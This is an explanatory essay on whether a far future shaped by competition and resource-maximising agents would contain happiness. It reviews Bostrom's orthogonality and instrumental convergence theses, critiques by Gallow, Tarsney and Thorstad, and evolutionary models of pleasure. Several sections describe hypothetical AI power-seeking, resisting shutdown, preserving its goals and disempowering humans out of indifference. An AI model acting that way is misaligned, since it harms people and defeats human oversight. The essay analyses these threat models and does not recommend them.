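# Happiness as a Goal for the Far Future When Optimisation Favours Resource Acquisition

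## The argument and the ideas it uses

Many philosophers have held that we should promote happiness, either our own or everyone's. Futurists, who study where technology and society may be heading over centuries or longer, have raised a difficulty for pursuing this goal in the far future. Over long periods, whatever is best at acquiring resources such as land, energy, matter or money comes to hold most of them, and so has most of the influence over what happens next. But whatever is best at acquiring resources may not be happy. If it isn't, a rich and technologically advanced civilisation could contain very little happiness, even if nobody wanted that.

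The idea descends from an argument by the English political economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834) that higher wages could not last without some check on births. Better-paid workers would raise more surviving children, he argued, and the extra workers would drive wages down again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) extended the worry from wages to everything that makes life worth living. *The Future of Human Evolution*, which he had circulated in draft since 2001, considers whether competition among technologically advanced beings could eliminate conscious or enjoyable life while intelligence and complexity kept growing. Futurists and their critics have argued about it since, often on blogs. In *The End of Suffering?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered a student who feared that technology would abolish suffering and leave life pointless. Aaronson thought the fear was misplaced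 because population would grow to use up any stock of resources, however large, and scarcity would bring the suffering back. One of his readers replied that Malthus was wrong on the facts, because birth rates fall once people become affluent enough.

### The four steps

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. What lasts is what gains resources.
2. Gaining resources and being happy are different things.
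3. A future left to optimisation may therefore hold little happiness.
4. So people who care about happiness must protect it on purpose, drop it as the target, or choose another target.

The first step depends on how growth compounds. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 1 per cent. The faster group has about 2.7 times as much as the slower after a century, and about 19,000 times as much after a thousand years. By then the slower group is some 21,000 times richer than when it began, but its share of the total has fallen to almost nothing. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two meanings of "lasts". In one case the winners take what the losers own, until the losers run out of resources and die out. In the other the losers carry on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He counts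 both as disasters, the second because so many resources could have been put to better use.

The winner of such a race may be a stripped-down version of what entered it. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala (2012) gives the example of Spiegelman's monster, a strand of viral RNA that outcompeted the original strands in a test tube by shedding the parts it no longer needed there. He fears that people will likewise shed parts of their nature as technology loosens the constraints they live under, and that those who refuse will lose to those who don't.

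The least surprising step in the argument is that resources and happiness differ. Michael Anissimov and Mijic open *The Utopia Force*, a magazine article about what intelligent machines might do for human life, by asking why anyone should care about such machines when, on their reading of the studies, possessions and technology stop making people happier beyond a certain point. The argument requires only that one can rise without the other, as when a promotion brings a larger salary and a longer commute. Even if wealth and happiness have gone together in most lives so far, they could separate under stronger competition.

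The third step uses the word "may" because Bostrom does not predict an unhappy future. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, named after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. This is the belief that evolution, having led from simple replicators to minds, language and rising living standards, will go on leading somewhere good. He doubts this because past progress may have been luck, and because the trend could still turn even if that progress was nearly inevitable. To show why the record is weak evidence, he supposes that life dies out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it starts, before anyone there can wonder about its origins. Observers would still find themselves on one of the lucky planets, looking back on an unbroken run of success, so they would see much the same history whether success was common or rare.

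People who accept the argument this far can respond in different ways. Bostrom wants to protect happiness and the other things people value through worldwide coordination, so that those who keep them are no longer at a competitive disadvantage. He rejects the alternative of dropping happiness as the target and letting the future go to whoever is fittest. If a plague killed all mammals, he argues, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be a good thing. Others would choose a different goal from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, recounts in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* how a futurist told him that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery better than the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. Anissimov and Mijic discuss giving a very powerful AI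 the goal of doing whatever humanity would decide on after careful thought, which may or may not be happiness.

### The terms

A singularity is a supposed period of very fast technological change after machines surpass human intelligence. The world could change as much during a two-week holiday as it did between a great-grandmother's childhood and one's own. In a paper on machine ethics, Muehlhauser uses "intelligence explosion" as another name for it and considers an AI that improves itself until no one can control it. Futurists disagree about who would be living in such a world. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to end suffering through biotechnology, described three possibilities in a comment under Aaronson's post: machines race ahead and replace humans, humans and machines merge, or humans rewrite their own genes and become the superintelligence themselves. The argument about happiness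 does not depend on any of these, because ordinary competition could lead to the same outcome more slowly.

An optimisation process is anything that reliably pushes the world towards some outcomes over others. A thermostat is a very small one, since it brings the room back to twenty degrees whether someone opens a window or lights the oven. Larger ones include a general planning a campaign and natural selection, which has no planner.

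A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes and so determines what an agent chooses. For example, a satnav set to "fastest route" scores each route by its travel time and picks the shortest, presumably without feeling any urgency. Many philosophers also use "utility" to mean wellbeing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) notes, so someone who confuses the two meanings may believe that an agent with a high score must be doing well. A utility function in the sense used here doesn't indicate how the agent feels, or whether it feels anything.

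Fitness is how fast a type of organism, mind or organisation increases its share of the population or of resources. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect opposed to birth control, whose women have nine children on average, and contrasts them with a movement whose members have renounced having children so that humanity can die out, and whose fitness is therefore zero. He also applies the term to the spread of forms of organisation, such as a franchise that opens a branch in every town, and to the copying of uploads, which are minds run as software after a detailed scan of a brain. In all these cases, fitness is calculated by counting copies or assets, and enjoyment is not counted.

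Happiness here means the felt pleasantness of experience, as with a warm bath, a good joke or the absence of toothache. Much research on happiness instead measures life satisfaction, which is a favourable attitude to one's life as a whole. The two can differ sharply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a suffering artist who feels wretched much of the time but does not care greatly about feelings and wholeheartedly affirms her life. Satisfaction also depends on the standard people judge their lives by. A cancer patient may be more satisfied with his life than before his diagnosis, because he has come to prize gratitude and fortitude, while believing that he is worse off. A whole nation might report high satisfaction only because its people will settle for anything short of agony.

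The argument is that happiness in the sense of felt experience could disappear. The difference between this and life satisfaction matters a great deal for the far future, because competition might favour workers who approve of their lives but enjoy none of it. Those workers would still report high life satisfaction in a survey.

Wellbeing is a broader idea than happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as what is non-instrumentally good for a person, meaning good in itself and not merely as a way of getting something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* contrasts it with money, which is useful for what it brings, while wellbeing is what ultimately makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether wellbeing consists of pleasure, of getting what one wants, or of goods such as friendship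 and achievement, and happiness in the felt sense is only one candidate. Goals can also be instrumental or final. A family saving for a house has money as an instrumental goal, and the house, or their life in it, is closer to a final one. A miser has made money his final goal. A resource maximiser is an agent like the miser, on any scale, whose final goal is to gain and use resources.

### Two kinds of optimiser

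"Optimisation favours resource acquisition" can mean either that a single agent plans to get resources or that, without any such planning, a selection process leaves more resources with whoever happens to get them.

On one imaginary street, a café owner studies her rivals, forgoes profit for two years to attract customers, and then buys the premises next door. She has a goal, a forecast and a plan. On another street, none of the café owners thinks about expansion. They care about coffee, or company, or getting out of the house. But they all have to pay rent every month, and after ten years the cafés still open are the ones that made money. The remaining owners may want just what they wanted at the start, but because the less profitable cafés have closed, a visitor might conclude that they too put money first.

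Design and selection can both hit a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) illustrates this with flight. Very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine and very few genomes code for working wings, yet people have designed aircraft and evolution has produced wings. A planner can accept a loss now for a gain later and discard a bad design before building it, whereas selection has no foresight and works only on the variants that exist. Selection needs a population whose members differ, some way for the differences to persist, and unequal success in spreading. It can also produce agents that don't pursue the outcome it favours. People's ancestors all reproduced, yet as Bostrom points out, few people try to maximise their offspring by donating to every sperm or egg bank that would accept them.

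Selection can also shape whole societies. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture, which he attributes to competitive pressure rather than to anyone's decision.

The remedy depends on whether resource acquisition is driven by a single planning agent or by selection among competitors. A single agent's goal could be changed. Selection has no goal, so the conditions that reward ruthlessness have to change instead. Replacing one ruthless competitor with a kind one achieves little if another ruthless one can take its place. Planning and selection can also work together. Bostrom observes that powers which expect to lose by spending on enjoyment may cut back before any rival overruns them. The expectation of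 selection then changes their behaviour before anyone has been eliminated.

### Three separate claims

The complaint that the winners of such a contest would not be happy can mean that the optimiser is indifferent to the welfare of others, that it has no happiness of its own, or that it suffers. Natural selection has no mental life, so when it is the optimiser, the last two claims are about the winners it produces.

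A person can be indifferent to others without being joyless or in pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Genghis Khan, whose life one observer might call happy because he got what he wanted, and another might call sad and impoverished because he did evil. If he also enjoyed himself, then he felt fine while caring nothing about his victims' welfare.

A hospital charity has no happiness of its own. Bostrom notes that people generally assume corporations and states have no consciousness beyond that of their members and cannot feel pleasure or pain, and the same presumably goes for charities. Yet the charity exists to make patients better, and its staff and rules direct its money to that purpose. So something that lacks happiness need not be indifferent to others or suffer.

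A parent awake for the third night with a sick child is suffering. The parent also plainly cares about someone else's welfare and may be laughing with the child by the weekend.

Forecasts about the far future often concern only one of the three. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik worries that an advanced AI might contain subroutines, or small programs, that resemble the pain programs in human brains closely enough to suffer. They could stay in wide use anyway for the sake of profit and power. The suffering would then belong to parts of the optimiser, and the system as a whole might feel nothing. Tomasik sees about a 70 per cent chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces, leaving aside possible compromises between people with different values. He counts only suffering, not happiness,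 so the figure is compatible with a future that also contains a great deal of joy.

Suffering also does not necessarily follow from scarcity. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Sotala granted that scarcity usually makes people suffer as they are now, but thought it possible in principle to create a mind that feels mildly good when starving and very good when fed. Such a mind would still have a reason to look for food.

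## Why an agent that maximises resources need not be happy or care about us

An agent intelligent enough to run an economy or settle other planets might still not treat people well. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If intelligence and goals were the two perpendicular axes of a graph, he thinks nearly every point on it would be a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have a great deal of this skill and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

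One objection is that a very intelligent agent would discover the truth about right and wrong and act on it. Bostrom replies that, even if there is such a truth, an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts, or could have other desires strong enough to override them. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

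Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. A system trained for a particular task may be much more likely to want to do that task than to count sand.

### Why most goals make resources useful

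We might be able to guess what an intelligent agent would want along the way even if we knew nothing about its ultimate goal. Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, made this argument about a chess-playing robot, but it also applies to agents with other goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, gives the reasoning. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, although neither is part of its goal. It also has a reason to hurry, since resources gained early can be used for longer and kept from others.

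Bostrom calls his version the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources after reaching it. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, then to check that its tests were reliable, and so on. Each test would add less certainty than the last, but if using the resources had no downside and the agent had no better use for them, it would keep going. Similarly, an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy's matter to defend it.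 This might require few resources at the start, because a single self-copying spacecraft could begin the process. Bostrom adds that this reasoning is weaker for agents that lack technology needing so little investment, and for agents facing rivals as powerful as themselves.

### Whether agents would act on those reasons

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he won't spend his life trying to get it, because he values the time more and would probably fail. If an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

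To test the thesis more generally, Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random. Before the draw, we don't expect her to like any one outcome more than another, and knowing how much she likes one tells us nothing about how much she likes the rest. In a single decision, she is then equally likely to prefer either of any two options, because for every set of desires that would make her choose the gold mine, an equally likely mirror-image set would make her leave it alone.

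Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more options or makes a series of decisions. She leans towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and having more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine others on the following days. If each of the ten is equally likely to be her favourite, and she doesn't mind waiting, she will wait nine times in ten. But the same reasoning would favour a round of Russian roulette that led to further choices over a safe option that ended the game, so this is not a bias towards resources or even survival.

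*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends convergence. It defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position allows everything that another does and a little more in every direction, almost any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose the stronger position. There, it can take the best plan available in the weaker position and improve it by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Having more money, energy or computing power is roughly like being in the stronger position, since these resources help with whatever an agent is trying to do.

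The two results differ partly because of what the agents can care about. Gallow's Sia may care how an outcome is reached, so she might prefer not to interrupt her calculation of pi to collect raw materials. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. He acknowledges that an aversion to seeking power would weaken his strongest result, and that real choices usually open some possibilities while closing others. He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions so that randomly chosen agents always lean towards the higher-ranked one. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly wants to prevent a few disasters, while one that finds most outcomes poor wants to bring about its few favourites, and these aims require different kinds of power.

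Tarsney thinks convergence predicts much more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost all of them would be drawn to such power, unless they were already set to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying to get it. In a world of many competing powers, where no agent has a good chance of gaining that much power, he thinks convergence may predict rather little.

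Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that agents would pursue power even if this meant permanently disempowering humanity, not just that power would be useful to them or that they would want some of it.

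Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that other writers have used to support such fears. The theorem takes the values an agent gives to different states of the world and considers ways of shuffling them among those states. Being switched off is a single state with no way out, while staying on leads to many states, so most shuffles put the highest value on a state the agent can reach only by staying on. In reply, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. Someone could object that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that would mean the number of states shows little about whether an agent would resist being switched off.

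Thorstad's more basic complaint is that the agent was never likely to have the shuffled values. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a kerb than to help her across the road, and most shuffles of his own values would have him harm her. That does not make him likely to do it, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random. He thinks a capable system trained on a broad range of material would also be unlikely to end up with monstrous values. To illustrate this, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and explained why. The exchange is evidence that the model could recognise the objection, but weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do when it had something to gain.

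*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to defend the argument against Gallow by appealing to what an agent needs in order to persist. This defence assumes nothing about how goals are distributed, but the paper concedes that the size of the effect is an open question. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies language models trained on tasks with checkable answers. It concludes that the philosophical criticisms "do not dissolve the safety concern" but change what evidence is needed.

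*Down with the Old orthogonality thesis, up with the New* reports tournaments in which programs had to divide scarce resources. A turn-taking strategy won, and hoarding backfired. A commenter objected that the players were too alike, and that someone born smart, strong and Pharaoh of Egypt might do very well by hoarding. The tournaments are therefore better evidence about competition among equals than about an agent that no coalition could punish.

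### Resources as a means and as the final goal

These objections concern agents that want something else and might seek resources to get it. They matter much less for a resource maximiser, which wants resources by definition. It is still uncertain whether such an agent would ever exist, either because someone built it or because selection favoured it.

The two kinds of agent can behave alike for a long time. A chess robot and a resource maximiser might both start by buying computer chips. But the robot would give up a warehouse full of chips to win more games, and it would not want a coal mine that didn't help it play chess. The resource maximiser would want the mine for its own sake, and would trade the chips only for something that counted as more resources. A chess robot that needed coal to run its computers would be just as dangerous as the resource maximiser to a village on top of the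 coal.

An agent that always wants more resources may be especially harmful to everyone else. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures that powerful agents will almost always try to disempower others if they are certain of their objective, it has no upper limit, and more always counts as better. Other people might get in the way, and such an agent never has enough to tolerate that. The paper also conjectures that agents uncertain about their objectives would leave others alone unless those others threatened a wide range of possible objectives. Neither conjecture has been proved, but a pure resource maximiser meets all the conditions of the first.

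### How indifference leads to harm

Suppose an agent chooses the plan with the highest utility, U = R + wH. R is the amount of resources it ends up with, H is 1 if humans thrive and 0 if they do not, and w is the weight the agent gives to human thriving. Plan A leaves the agent with 100 units of resources, and humans thrive. Plan B leaves it with 100.001 units, and humans do not thrive.

| Plan | R | H | U when w = 0 | U when w = 0.002 |
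|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100.002 |
| B | 100.001 | 0 | 100.001 | 100.001 |

With w = 0 the agent chooses B, and humanity loses everything so that the agent can gain one part in 100,000 more resources. The agent is indifferent to people, not hostile. If B had brought in slightly less than A, it would have chosen A and left people in peace. A hostile agent would have a negative w and would give up resources to do harm. With w = −5, for example, plan A scores only 95, so the agent would prefer a plan that ruined humanity and left the agent with 96 units. An indifferent agent never gives up resources to hurt people or to avoid hurting them.

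The agent prefers Plan A when 100 + w is greater than 100.001, or when w is greater than 0.001. More generally, it spares humanity only when w is greater than what it would gain by sacrificing us.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an agent that does not care about humans at all will not preserve us just because doing so takes few resources, though it seems that a tiny amount of concern should be enough. They make this argument in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Similarly, hardly anyone gives the nearest anthill the small amount of sugar it would take to keep it well fed. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or around two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. People also need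 a working planet, but the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

The disagreement is therefore about whether w would be zero. A contributor to the discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* thinks it might well not be zero. He argues that people care a little about cows getting what cows actually want, and would not kill them for arbitrarily insignificant reasons. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of any weak agents that existed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

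Whether a millionth of the agent's resources is enough depends on how much it would have to give up to treat people well. In the example above that was one part in 100,000, so an agent willing to give up exactly a millionth would still choose B. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would take far less than a millionth of the Sun's output. But the share could be much larger early on, when the agent has only one planet to work with and people might still switch it off or build a rival. The agent might therefore harm people in its first ten years, even if it would be willing to give up what kindness required after a thousand.

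Even a large weight may not be safe. Suppose w is 50, so that human thriving counts for as much as half the resources in plan A. Plan A now scores 150, but a third plan that yields 200 units and ruins humanity scores 200, so the agent chooses it. H can never be more than 1, while R has no upper limit, so for any fixed w some gain in resources outweighs it. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping", and he uses "catastrophic underweighting" for agents that care far too little about human disempowerment from the start. He thinks arguments for catastrophe need something like one of these, and that nobody has shown either to be likely. An agent that reserved a fixed share of its resources for people would avoid the swamping, because the amount reserved would grow with its resources.

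Another reply is that the agent may care about the wrong thing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that niceness does not lie on a single scale, so an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time need not be 95 per cent nice. Suppose the agent values humans' existence but not their thriving. It could keep a few people in a small museum, using 0.0001 units, and have 100.0009 left. By its own standard the museum is as good as plan A and uses fewer resources, so the agent prefers the museum however large the weight w is. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that being valued as historical relics would be horrible.

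This may be why *But why would the AI kill us* claims that making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it good goals. The claim makes more sense if the hard part is getting H right and making sure the agent keeps caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, rather than choosing the size of w, since a small number is no harder to write down than a large one.

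An agent's slight concern for people might not last. Bostrom suggests that an agent might delete part of its utility function if storing it took more resources than it was likely to be worth, and a very small w would be an obvious choice. But his argument for keeping one's goals also applies to small goals, because an agent that cares slightly about people now has a slight reason to make sure that it still will. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that being rational about means requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, neither an agent's greed nor its kindness is guaranteed to last. A commenter in the discussion of slightly "nice" AIs adds that competition is especially likely to erode very small amounts of caring.

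An agent that cared about us only slightly would therefore save us if it cared about what people actually need and if meeting those needs continued to take few resources. We can't tell from the example how likely that is. The cows give some reason for hope, even though people eat them.

### Whether the agent could be happy

A high utility score is no evidence that an agent is happy, so we can't assume that a future in which it takes everything would contain even the agent's own happiness. If we subtract 1,000 from every score in the example with w = 0, plan A gets −900 and plan B gets −899.999. The agent still chooses B and does everything else as before. Gallow uses the same fact in his proofs, where shifting all of Sia's scores by the same amount, or stretching the scale, does not change which choice is rational. It would be strange if subtracting 1,000 took an agent from bliss to misery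 without changing anything it does.

A reward signal is not pleasure either. In reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error, the reward is a number that the training procedure uses to make some behaviour more likely. In a game that always lasts 100 moves, one programmer might give 1 for each good move and 0 for each bad one, while another gives 0 for a good move and −1 for a bad one. The same style of play is best under both schemes, and we would not conclude that one machine feels pleasure and the other pain. Even an agent that took control of its reward signal and set it to the maximum would not necessarily feel anything.

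*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* (a wireheader gets pleasure by stimulating the brain directly, and a paperclipper is an agent that wants only paperclips) argues that satisfying a reward function doesn't always have value. It gives the example of an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and another labelled "pain". Few people would care which way it was set. One commenter agreed, but thought that we can still learn about minds unlike our own. He argued that a rat that seeks out brain stimulation probably enjoys it, because its brain chemistry resembles that of a happy human and it acts as if it wants more. A machine may provide only the behavioural evidence, acting as if it wants more without having anything like that chemistry.

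In *Losing the Future*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that efficient thinking will turn out not to require consciousness, so an artificial agent might feel nothing at all. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chose moves by estimating its chances of winning, and they see no reason why it would have played better if guided by pleasure and pain. They also think that research on how minds work has usually revealed more ways to do a job, and has rarely shown that the human way is the only one. Even a superintelligence that began with feelings might remove them if they did not serve its goals.

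They stress that this is a guess, and that they do not know whether the most efficient kind of reflection is conscious. They think a superintelligence is significantly less than 50 per cent likely to care about consciousness, and even less likely to care about happy experiences. These figures are only about what it would value, and it might have feelings without valuing them. They also allow that training might happen to give an AI something like happiness and make it want more.

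An agent's origin also affects how likely it is to have feelings. Deep Blue is a good model for a machine designed to do a job, but a poor one for an upload. If a scan of a human brain became a resource maximiser after years of editing, it could have kept much of what makes people feel pleasure, or the editing could have removed it. Feelings might also occur in parts of a system even if the whole had none, as in Tomasik's worry about suffering subroutines.

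### What hedonism and desire theories imply

If the agent feels nothing, it has no wellbeing according to hedonism, the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, acquiring more resources is neither good nor bad for the agent, and any value would have to come from the lives of whoever else is left.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants, whether or not one feels any satisfaction. On many versions, if a mother wants her emigrant son to prosper and he does, her life goes better even if she never hears from him again. An unfeeling agent that wanted resources and got them might therefore be doing extremely well. Some will take this as a reason to reject the theory, much as *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* predicts that few people would be pleased by a universe full of paperclips.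 A desire theorist can avoid the conclusion by holding that only the desires of conscious beings matter, but then the agent's wellbeing again depends on whether it is conscious.

If its desires do count, whether an agent that always wants more can ever be satisfied depends on what "more" means. If the agent wants more than it has now, each acquisition satisfies one desire and immediately creates another, and it may feel no delight in between. If it wants as much as it can possibly get, it has not fully succeeded until there is nothing left for it to take.

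Bostrom notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually carry the remaining galaxies out of reach, so even a perfect resource maximiser must one day make its last acquisition. At that point it will have achieved its goal if it wanted as much as possible, but if it wanted always to have more than before, it will fail from then on. It would own the same galaxies in either case, and for a hedonist, whether the outcome was good or bad for the agent would still depend on whether it felt anything.

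## Why evolution made happiness a signal and not a goal

An artificial agent might pursue resources without feeling anything, but people and many other animals have feelings, which natural selection produced. If feelings spread because they helped our ancestors leave descendants, we should expect them to change behaviour in useful ways, but we have no particular reason to expect them to be pleasant on the whole.

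### How an animal can serve fitness without wanting it

*Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky's essay on why people want so many different things, gives the example of an animal that eats sugary food in autumn and so stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. No animal before humans could work out that eating an apple in October would lead to offspring in July. Animals didn't need to, because the apple tasted good straight away and they only had to learn how to get more. Those that enjoyed the right foods left more descendants, so taste became a rough guide to fitness, although the animals wanted only the food.

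Contraception shows that pleasure can occur without the reproduction it evolved to encourage. People enjoy sex that cannot lead to a child, because the brain produces the pleasure whether or not conception is possible. They could hardly have been aiming at inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, a gene's success in spreading through its carrier and the carrier's relatives), because nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century.

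*Thou Art Godshatter* also considers a creature that does aim at fitness. It would eat because it had worked out that food helps it reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as they stopped helping. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a burden on them, and would then kill herself. Yudkowsky argues that such a creature wouldn't need hunger to keep it from starving, because it would eat if it wanted descendants and knew that starving would prevent them.

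He thinks such a creature is possible in principle but was unlikely to evolve. It would need to know a great deal about what leads to reproductive success, much of which biologists worked out only in the last century. Learning from pleasure and pain also evolved millions of years before planning. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the food, sex and status they already enjoyed, which required a much smaller change to the brain than starting again. Selection for reproductive success alone had produced many separate desires, which he calls "a thousand shards of desire".

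The economists Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, give a further reason for guiding animals by feelings instead of fixed instructions. The best way to get ahead may change much faster than genes can, for example from clearing fields to learning a programming language. An inherited pleasure in satisfying hunger still leads people to food at a drive-through restaurant, which no inherited instruction could have specified. Pleasure in intermediate successes also helps because the birth of a healthy child is too rare for people to learn from by trial and error.

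In *Biological welfare economics*, Burnham and Phelan (2023) claim that natural selection shaped all human emotions for the sole purpose of changing behaviour to maximise relative reproductive success. They use this claim to criticise economists who judge how well a society is doing by how happy its members are, though whether the origin of happiness counts against its value is a separate, ethical question. "Sole" may be too strong, since some feelings could be side effects of others. But even if only a weaker version of their claim is true, we have no evolutionary reason to expect lasting contentment.

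### Why happiness is steepest around what we expect

To work out how happiness would best serve as a guide, Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, imagine a hunter-gatherer deciding where to look for fruit. She sees things that no instinct could have foreseen, such as which trees are bearing fruit today and what dangers lie on the way. She then picks the plan that promises her the most happiness on average. Her happiness depends on how much fruit she brings home, and they ask which way of turning fruit into happiness would lead her to bring home the most.

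The model assumes that happiness has a floor and a ceiling, because a finite brain can produce only so much reward. It also assumes that a person cannot rank two plans if their expected happiness differs by less than some small amount, ε.

Both limits matter. If she could detect any difference, any rule that gave her more happiness for more fruit would work. If happiness had no ceiling, it could rise so steeply with each extra fruit that she would never miss a difference worth noticing. With both limits, a steeper rise in one part of the range leaves less room for happiness to rise in the rest. Some physical evidence supports a ceiling. Robson and Samuelson cite research in which neurons in the brain's pleasure centres responded more and more to electrical stimulation, until stronger stimulation made no difference.

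Suppose the forager can distinguish only ten levels of happiness, and a day's food can range from 0 to 1,000 units. If the levels cover the whole range evenly, each covers 100 units, so a plan that brings 515 units feels the same as one that brings 545. If the levels cover only the range from 450 to 550, each covers 10 units, and the second plan feels three levels better than the first. But 600 and 900 now feel the same, because both are above the scale, and so do 100 and 400, because both are below it. This hardly matters if she nearly always has to choose between plans that bring close to 500 units.

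Rayo and Becker think of happiness as a measuring instrument that works best when it is adjusted to current conditions. The eye adjusts in a similar way, with the pupil widening in the dark and narrowing in bright light.

Their model replaces the ten levels with a continuous scale from 0 to 1. Let φ, also between 0 and 1, be the quality of a plan, with φ = 1 for the best one available. The amount of fruit, y, is the plan's average yield plus or minus some luck, and f(y | φ) gives the probability density of each amount under a plan of quality φ. Let φ* be the worst plan that the forager still cannot tell from the best. If V(y) is the happiness that y brings, her expected happiness is higher under the best plan than under φ* by

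∫ V(y) [f(y | 1) − f(y | φ*)] dy

A larger gap makes it easier to reject the worse plan. The gap is largest if V is 1 for every amount of fruit that is more likely under the best plan, and 0 for every amount that is more likely under φ*. Because the distribution of luck in the model has a single peak, the two probability curves cross only once, between the two average yields. Happiness should therefore be 0 below that point and 1 above it. As ε gets smaller, φ* approaches the best plan, and the jump from 0 to 1 moves to the yield she expects if she chooses well.

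Suppose the best plan yields 500 units on average, and luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. The forager cannot detect differences in expected happiness smaller than 0.05. If happiness rose in a straight line from 0 at 0 units to 1 at 1,000, she could not tell the best plan from one that yielded up to 50 units less on average. With a step from 0 to 1 near 500 units, she could reject any plan more than about 6 units worse. The step makes her a much better forager, but it also leaves her at the bottom of the scale on about half her days, even when she always chooses the best plan.

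Real people also have feelings between bliss and misery, and small changes to the model make the step smoother. Rayo and Becker find that if extreme feelings strain the body, the best curve is S-shaped and still steepest near the expected outcome. Robson and Samuelson suppose instead that the person can see whether times are good or bad but inherited feelings cannot depend on this directly. Happiness then rises in several steps, one for each kind of circumstance. In an example they solve exactly, the height of each step is proportional to the square root of how common the circumstance is, so one that occurs four times as often gets a step twice as high.

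### Getting used to things and comparing ourselves with others

A step at 500 is useful only while 500 is a good forecast. Suppose good conditions tend to last, so a valley rich in fruit yesterday will probably be rich today. If the forager always chooses well, yesterday's yield is the best forecast of today's, so the step should move to that level. She is then happy if she does better than yesterday and unhappy if she does worse.

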